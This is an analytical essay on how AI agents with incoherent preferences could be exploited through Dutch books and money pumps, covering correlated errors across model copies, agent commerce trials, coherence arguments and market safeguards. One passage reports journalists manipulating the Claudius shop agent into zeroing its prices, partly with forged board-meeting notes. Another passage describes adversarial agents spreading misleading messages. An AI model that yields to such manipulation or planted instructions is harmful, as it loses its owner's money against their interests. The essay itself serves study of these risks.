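Buyers' random mistakes also weaken competition. Laibson compares markets in which buyers misjudge each product's value by a random amount. If those errors follow a bell curve, the mark-up with a thousand sellers is still 48% of the mark-up with ten, and with a million sellers it is still 32%. With more sellers, a buyer is more likely to badly overrate one of their products. An AI buyer whose choices vary from one run to the next would face the same problem, although it could reduce the variation by judging each product several times and averaging.

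### One flaw, many copies

The dealer who studied one household's shopping in 1991 would have learned little about the next household, because each has its own tastes. But thousands of AI agents may run on the same model, so an exploiter who finds a flaw in one can try it on all the others.

Suppose finding the flaw costs $1,000, and each agent that has it will stake $100 once. Against agents as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, the exploiter gains 21 cents from each and needs about 4,800 agents to recover the cost. Against agents like Mistral Small 3.2, about 50 would be enough. After that, nearly all the gain from each additional agent is profit. The exploiter could also get much of the information that Lanier and colleagues' exploiter needs by testing the same model privately.

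There is some evidence that copies go wrong together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each and had them bet on the answers to questions with two options. When one copy was wrong, the others usually were too, and the correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70. They converted this to a number of independent forecasters:

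N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 10 copies and a correlation ρ of 0.70, this gives 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. The result was no higher with forty copies. The correlation between models from different companies was 0.40, so even a mix of models shared many errors.

Part of the cause seems to be preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this stage and found that the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. This kind of training may make models' mistakes more uniform.

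These results concern shared errors rather than shared incoherence, and the models were small. The questions were also designed around common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlation. Andrews and Sarkar's work is more relevant, because GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answer when they asked a question again. Two agents that run on that model and receive the same prompt should therefore be vulnerable to nearly the same Dutch book. Agents with different owners will have different prompts, though, and a stray remark could change the model's incoherence tenfold. An exploiter would need a flaw that persists across prompts, or enough control over the conversation to make the differences between prompts irrelevant.

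Begin and colleagues suggest that predictable blind spots could attract adversaries, and they put hostile agents into their market to bet against the truth. The market's pricing rule made each extra share more expensive, so moving the price against a confident majority cost a lot. When the hostile agents had a rule to skip trades at unfavourable prices, they declined about 45% of them. A trader who knew that the copies were wrong would instead bet on the truth. The copies' mistake would make the right answer cheap, and a share bought for 20 cents would pay $1.

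Copies also make a flaw easier to remove. Once a developer learns of it, one update can fix every agent that runs on the model, whereas no single update could do the same for 396 households. Ten thousand identical trades would also be easier to notice than one. The exploiter might do best to take little from each agent, but rivals could still find the same flaw and compete away the gain.

### Agents that spend real money

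By late 2026, AI agents were trading real goods and money, but the sums were small in the best-documented cases. Project Deal's agents traded about $4,000 worth of goods without human approval. Some traders work at a larger scale. Begin and colleagues report that Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on real events, support algorithmic traders, and that language-model agents are becoming active there. An agent on such an exchange trades at prices set by competition among many people. The exchange is close to the market in Laibson and Yariv's theorem, and it is much safer for an incoherent agent than a private bet at its own odds.

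Project Vend has the clearest record of losses. Anthropic had a model, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and staff quickly learned to persuade it to give up money. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the company's account of how staff used Slack messages to get discount codes, and then got Claudius to cut prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Its biggest loss came from buying a large number of metal cubes and selling them for less than they had cost.

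A second trial, in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, went worse. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius over Slack and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI agent. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them away. The *Journal*'s report, which To Vima republished, says that the journalists had talked it into buying the PlayStation for "marketing purposes". Claudius finished more than $1,000 in debt.

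That is about $15 per journalist. To make $1,000 from a Dutch book against GPT-OSS-120B, a bettor would need to stake almost half a million dollars. The journalists needed only a good story and some persistence, with no knowledge of Claudius's preferences. But they were people rather than rival agents, and many took part for fun, at the invitation of a company that wanted to find weaknesses.

The metal cube trades look most like a money pump, because they left the shop poorer than if it had refused them all. But Claudius gave in to customers who kept asking for discounts. There is no sign that it valued a cube more when buying than when selling, and nobody reported selling a cube back to it.

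The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, though people could still manipulate it. Anthropic also opened machines in New York and London and largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. Anthropic says there is still a wide gap between a capable shopkeeper and a completely robust one.

It is much harder to establish how many firms let agents pay without a person's approval, and how much those agents have lost. Firms have little reason to publish their agents' mistakes, and an owner might never notice a loss of 0.21%.

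In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that current trends lead to a vast, unplanned economy of AI agents that trade with one another and with people. They compare it to high-frequency trading, in which simple programs compete for tiny price differences faster than people can react. They expect AI assistants to negotiate in the same way, at increasing frequency, and people with better agents to get better deals.

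Speed would make small gains more worthwhile to an exploiter. A bet on tomorrow's share price ties up money for a day, but an exchange of goods can finish in a second. If each of the dean's three exchanges brought in a tenth of a cent, he would need a thousand rounds to make $3, which two agents could complete in minutes. To stop this, the exploited agent's owner would have to notice the pattern in a long list of tiny payments.

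Tomašev and colleagues point out that people will often be unable to oversee such trades as they happen, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Among other things, they propose a separate currency for agents, which would partly insulate the rest of the economy from agents' losses. A spending cap would limit a single owner's losses. A cap of $100 a day would limit the loss from a Dutch book like the one against GPT-OSS-120B to about 21 cents a day, but a seller who could plant an instruction might still take the whole $100.

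## Does losing to other agents make an agent more consistent?

A spending cap limits what an exploiter can take, but it doesn't change the preferences the exploiter used. Exploitation would make agents more coherent only if the losses changed those preferences or led people to replace the agents that have them.

### Three routes from a loss to a change

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways agents could become more coherent. An agent could notice that it is wasting money and reform its own preferences. The people who build agents, or the tests they use to pick successful ones, could make agents more coherent. Or coherent agents could beat incoherent ones in competition.

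Her example of waste is an assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered.

An observer could still call this rational, because the assistant may have wanted exactly that series of purchases. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to that behaviour. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that we can infer nothing about how advanced AI will behave from coherence alone. Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences that actually produced the behaviour. If the assistant cares about money and gym access but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

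This reply assumes that the agent has preferences separate from its behaviour. Grace accepts that the argument may not apply to a system that has only a tendency to act in certain ways. Many of the models in earlier sections changed their choices when researchers reordered the options, so it is unclear how many settled preferences they have that they could reform.

Having a reason to change is also not enough. The agent has to notice the waste, care about it and be able to alter itself. A deployed language model usually cannot rewrite its own parameters. It can write itself a note saying "do not upgrade the gym membership again", which changes what it does next time but not how it compares memberships.

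An owner can have a reason to change his agent even when its preferences are coherent. Suppose an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his agent then buys him one for $15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Grace points out that the two could have done better together. The agent has no preference cycle, so the owner would fix this by matching its values to his own.

Grace says that nobody knows how strong these forces are. They have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. For example, people still violate independence in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. She adds that the human record may be misleading, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took human evolution and culture far longer, and because some apparent inconsistency, such as hypocrisy, may have helped social animals.

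She also doubts whether an incoherent creature should, by its own preferences, want to reform. The dean's candidate, for example, must give up one of three preferences to break her cycle, and those preferences give her no basis for choosing which one.

### Hostile markets as a filter

In online discussions of AI safety, some people treat money pumps as small selection theorems, which are results showing that some process of selection favours agents with a certain property. They read the argument as a prediction that, in a place full of exploiters, agents with cyclic preferences will run out of money and agents without them will survive, rather than as a test of rationality.

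The main doubt is whether AI systems develop among agents that would exploit them. Human ancestors did, which gives a plausible story of how people became partly coherent. Developers select AI systems by training and testing them, and those tests need not include an exploiter. An advanced system might make itself coherent because it expects to meet exploiters later, but that assumes it already wants the coherence whose origin we are trying to explain.

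Defenders of the selection reading can answer that preference cycles waste resources even when nobody is exploiting the agent. An agent that prefers being near bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots could walk between three bowls forever. The wasted energy would put it at a disadvantage against rivals that stopped to eat. But the agent might enjoy the walk, and so be spending its energy on something it wants. An observer could not tell from its path alone which was true.

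### Refusing trades instead of changing preferences

Even a market full of exploiters might not produce agents that maximise expected utility, because an agent can protect itself by refusing certain trades. Agents with incomplete preferences are the clearest example.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a desk and a bicycle. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the desk plus $5 to the bicycle. If it still has no preference after the $5 is added, it isn't indifferent. Like the agent with the apple and the orange in the first section, it might swap the desk for the bicycle and then the bicycle for a scratched version of the desk.

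An agent can prevent this by never taking an option that ranks below something it has already turned down. After giving up the good desk, the agent refuses the scratched one and keeps the bicycle. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred the scratched desk to the bicycle.

The rule will never make such an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it holds. If it did, there would be a first time that the rule made the agent refuse an item B that it preferred to the item A it held. The rule would block B only if B ranked below some item C that the agent had turned down earlier, and by transitivity A would also rank below C. If the agent got A after turning down C, the rule would have stopped it from taking A. If it already held A when it turned down C, that was an earlier refusal of the same kind,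 so the refusal of B was not the first. Where a choice can remove the option of keeping what it has, the agent also needs to know which offers are coming and reason backwards from them.

Such an agent can have any number of gaps in its preferences without losing money in this way. No utility function represents the agent, because expected utility theory requires complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so this problem weakens the overall argument more than it first appears.

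The same rule would limit the dean's gains. The candidate gives up A for C and pays $20. When the dean offers B, she must refuse under the rule, because she ranks B below the A she gave up. But she prefers B to C, so she can follow the rule only by acting against what she wants at that moment. The proof above does not cover her, because her preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson objects to escaping money pumps in this way. His objection has force here, but much less against the agent with the desk and the bicycle, which never faces such a conflict.

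One reply is that the protected agent hardly differs from an expected utility maximiser. Once it has refused the scratched desk, it acts exactly as if it ranked the bicycle above the desk, so its memory and fixed rule could amount to coherence. This is persuasive for an agent with one gap in its preferences, but an agent with thousands of gaps could behave very differently from any maximiser, because its past choices would determine which options it would later accept.

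Another reply is that a search for the most capable agent will probably find something close to a maximiser anyway. That may be true, but then the coherence comes from the search and has little to do with exploiters. An agent can avoid losses in a market by refusing the trades that lead to them, without being close to a maximiser.

### People who learned from being pumped

Experiments on people come closest to directly testing whether agents make themselves more consistent. Many people show an inconsistency called preference reversal, in which they choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

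Suppose ticket S has a 90% chance of paying $10 and ticket R has a 10% chance of paying $100. A woman offered a choice between them takes S, but when asked the price at which she would buy or sell each, she says $8 for S and $12 for R. An exploiter sells her R for $12, swaps it for S, which she prefers, and buys S back for $8. She is back to having no tickets and has lost $4.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put subjects through a money pump of this general kind, and their preference reversals faded. This is good evidence that people can learn from losing money. But exploitation is easiest to notice in a simplified, market-like setting, and subjects who learn to price lottery tickets consistently may have learned only about lottery tickets. To show that they had become more consistent in general, an experimenter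 would have to test them afterwards on other choices, such as job offers or insurance, without warning them that they might be tricked.

People can also stop reversing their preferences without being money-pumped. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had subjects bid for lotteries in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, with immediate feedback. In the first round the usual reversals appeared, with or without real money at stake. After five rounds the subjects' bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals in the usual direction were no longer more common than reversals in the opposite direction.

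Subjects who priced lotteries individually instead of bidding against others got results similar to the auction's in the first round but not in the fifth. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. What people learned seems to have depended on the market they were in, which is a reason to expect it to carry over poorly to other settings. In another experiment, based on a 1979 design by Grether and Plott, watching a series of lotteries being played before choosing was enough to remove the reversals.

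Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on AI agents. Whoever runs it would have to decide what the agent can remember, because Cox and Grether's subjects had four rounds of experience by the time they reached the fifth. An agent that starts a new session for every purchase would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

### Training a model against a bettor

Developers can make a model coherent much more directly by training it. Andrews and Sarkar suggest having the model answer a group of linked questions, computing the best Dutch book against its answers, and penalising it by the bettor's guaranteed profit. This doesn't require correct answers, since the penalty depends only on whether the probabilities fit together. They expect the penalty to be a steadier signal than a reward estimated by another model, but they did not train a model this way.

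Andrews extends the idea to preferences, with penalties based on shopping choices and on investments under uncertainty. He suggests that a second model could look for new choice problems where the first has failed before. The second model would act as an exploiter, but the developer would run it and use its results to train the first. He also recommends describing the same problem in several ways and counting any disagreement as a violation. This would address the sensitivity to wording that makes today's models easy to manipulate.

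Developers have a reason to do this even if no exploiter exists, because coherence improves accuracy. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a share will rise and a 70% chance that it won't. Whichever happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49, or 0.58 in total. With 50% for each, the total would have been 0.50. Dragonevskiy builds on an older proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always reduces the total squared error.

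A model can also become harder to exploit without being trained for consistency. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who found this when they trained a model to forecast real events. A developer who only wants better forecasts may therefore accidentally make the model vulnerable to fewer Dutch books.

Dragonevskiy's own experiments come closest to showing a model become more consistent by losing to an adversary. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions. In some runs, he added a penalty equal to the largest profit a simple bettor could guarantee with the two kinds of bet described earlier, across question formats or on a statement and its negation.

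In the first version, two of the four runs with the penalty went wrong because the model became coherent by becoming inaccurate. A model can do this by giving every statement a probability of 50%, which no bettor can exploit but which is useless to the model's owner. Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewarded accurate probabilities and ran the experiment ten times.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with penalty and accuracy term |
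|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed profit, statement against negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit, across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The model became far less exploitable without becoming less accurate. It also improved on a type of question that the bettor had never bet on, which tested whether its comparisons were consistent. For example, if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. On these questions, training on facts alone raised the guaranteed profit from 0.0036 to 0.020, while training with the penalty lowered it to 0.0015. Ordinary training for usefulness can evidently make a model less coherent on kinds of question that nobody is checking.

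To find out what had caused the improvement, Dragonevskiy dropped the bettor and kept the accuracy term. Profit across formats returned to about the level of the model trained only on facts, so the bettor had caused that improvement. On negations, the accuracy term alone removed more than half of the profit. Results were less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one run in four collapsed, although four more runs with adjusted settings did not.

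Most of the test questions used sentence patterns like those in training, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary text. The experiments still show that losses can make a model more coherent when a developer uses them to train it. In a market, the exploiter keeps the money and the model's parameters stay the same. The developer, often a different company from the agent's owner, may never learn of the losses and so have no chance to train on them.

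Training may also be unable to remove every inconsistency. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must state incoherent probabilities and have intransitive preferences, so someone can always construct a Dutch book or a money pump against it. But the inconsistency may be too small to matter. A margin of 0.2 cents on each $1 bet would wipe out a guaranteed profit of 0.15 cents per $1 staked.

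Dragonevskiy gives a different reason to expect that agents won't become perfectly consistent. Checking whether a large set of linked probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. A model of limited size can therefore be coherent only up to some level of complexity. Exploiters face the same limit, because they cannot bet on an inconsistency they lack the computing power to find.

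Coherence would not make an agent serve its owner well, either. As Andrews stresses, a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals.

### Cheaper ways to stop losing

Few owners can retrain a model. Most would reach for something simpler, and several simple measures would work against the dean.

| Protection | Contract the candidate ends with | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, ready for another round | $60 a round |
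| Never take back a contract she has given up | B | $40 |
| Never take a contract ranked below one she has given up | C | $20 |
| Total spending limit of $50 | B | $40 |
| Daily spending limit of $20 | Changes every day | $20 a day |
| Refuse every exchange | A | Nothing |

None of these removes the cycle. Refusing to take back an old contract ends the pump but leaves her with B, which she ranks below the A she started with. A daily limit only slows the dean down, since he can return each morning. All of them except the spending limits and the blanket refusal need a record of past trades.

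The owner could also switch to a stronger model, as Anthropic did with its staff shop. That would probably reduce bad bargains and arithmetic errors, but it is less likely to fix incoherence, since the largest GPT-5.4 model was not the most consistent in Ajayi and colleagues' test.

Markets can also protect agents. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight sets of rules in a barter market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 unit of utility by making that good and gained 3 from consuming either of the others. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen instructed every agent to care only about its own total utility.

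Ng and Shen added simple programs that always cheated to a market that ran for 200 rounds. They added four after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150, which brought these programs to 47% of the market. The table gives the average honest agent's total utility.

| Rule | How it works | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Agents can hand a trade to a neutral party; if both do, neither can cheat | 1,556 |
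| Changing partners | Agents drop cheats and ask for new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program fines or suspends agents that misbehave | 1,288 |
| No rule | Agents can only talk, remember and refuse | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed deals carry a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to bring a case | 852 |
| Sanctions | Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

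Agents in every version of the market kept a record of how each partner had behaved, and much of honest agents' protection came from remembering cheats and refusing to deal with them. With no other protection, the average honest agent's utility fell only 11%, from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50, although almost half of the agents were cheats by then.

Mediation added to this because it was free and took a single step, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. Under the worst-performing rules, victims had to pay. An agent that paid to punish a cheat bore the whole cost while everyone else shared the benefit, and filing a complaint could cost an agent more than it recovered.

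The public reputation score did worse than having no rule. Part of the reason may be that it started at a perfect 1 and moved only a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, so a newcomer that cheated five times in a row would still have had a score of 0.59. But the reputation market was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Ng and Shen also ran each version only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

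They then tried to break mediation by replacing the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to do harm, and rewrote the instructions through six versions. The most damaging version combined misleading messages, meant to weaken trust between honest partners, with trade offers that wasted their time. Honest agents ended with 1,350, which Ng and Shen report as a loss of 13.3% compared with mediation with the simple cheats, not with a market without cheats.

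The market kept working, and its honest agents still earned more than honest agents had earned against the simple cheats in the market with no rule. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the first of the six versions raised honest agents' utility by 14%, so results may vary a lot from run to run. But trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the rounds after the first attackers arrived, so the attack probably had some real effect. Ng and Shen did not test the stronger attackers on the other seven rules, so mediation's lead over those rules might have been larger or smaller against these attackers.

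These protections deal with counterparts that fail to deliver, but the dean hands over every contract he promises, on terms the candidate accepted. She has no broken promise to report, so his reputation score would stay at 1. A mediator that guarantees both sides of a trade would carry out all three of his exchanges. To stop him, someone would have to look at the whole series and notice that she was back where she began. A market with these protections could therefore eliminate most of the losses in Ng and Shen's experiment without stopping a money pump. Because agents in that market would lose less overall, their owners would have less reason to look for one.

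### Losses that nobody feels

Competition between agents can remove the incoherent ones only if losses build up. Suppose two agents each earn 5% on their money in every round of trading, but one is incoherent and loses 0.21% of its money per round to a bettor. That rate is the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B. If both reinvest everything, the coherent agent will be 22% richer after 100 rounds and twice as rich after about 350. If their owners instead reset both budgets to $100 every morning, neither agent will pull ahead, and the incoherent agent's owner will simply earn slightly less.

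The owner might not see it there either. If the result of each $100 trade varies by about $5 for ordinary reasons, he would need roughly 2,300 trades before an average loss of 21 cents stood out clearly from the noise. An owner who does notice will compare the loss with the cost of fixing it. An agent that makes ten such trades a day loses about $2 daily, and a day of an engineer's work might cost more than the agent would lose in a year.

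Ample resources weaken all three of Grace's routes. An agent with plenty of money has little reason to examine its habits, an owner who can absorb the loss has more important things to fix, and a rival gains little from being slightly less wasteful. This may help explain why people have stayed incoherent, since few human inconsistencies are expensive enough to ruin anyone.

The pressure is strongest where margins are thin. A trading agent that earns 0.3% on each deal would lose 70% of its profit to the same bettor, and its owner would notice within weeks. The owner could retrain the agent, if he had the means, or tell it to offer bettors slightly worse odds, which would take an afternoon and leave its probabilities as incoherent as before.
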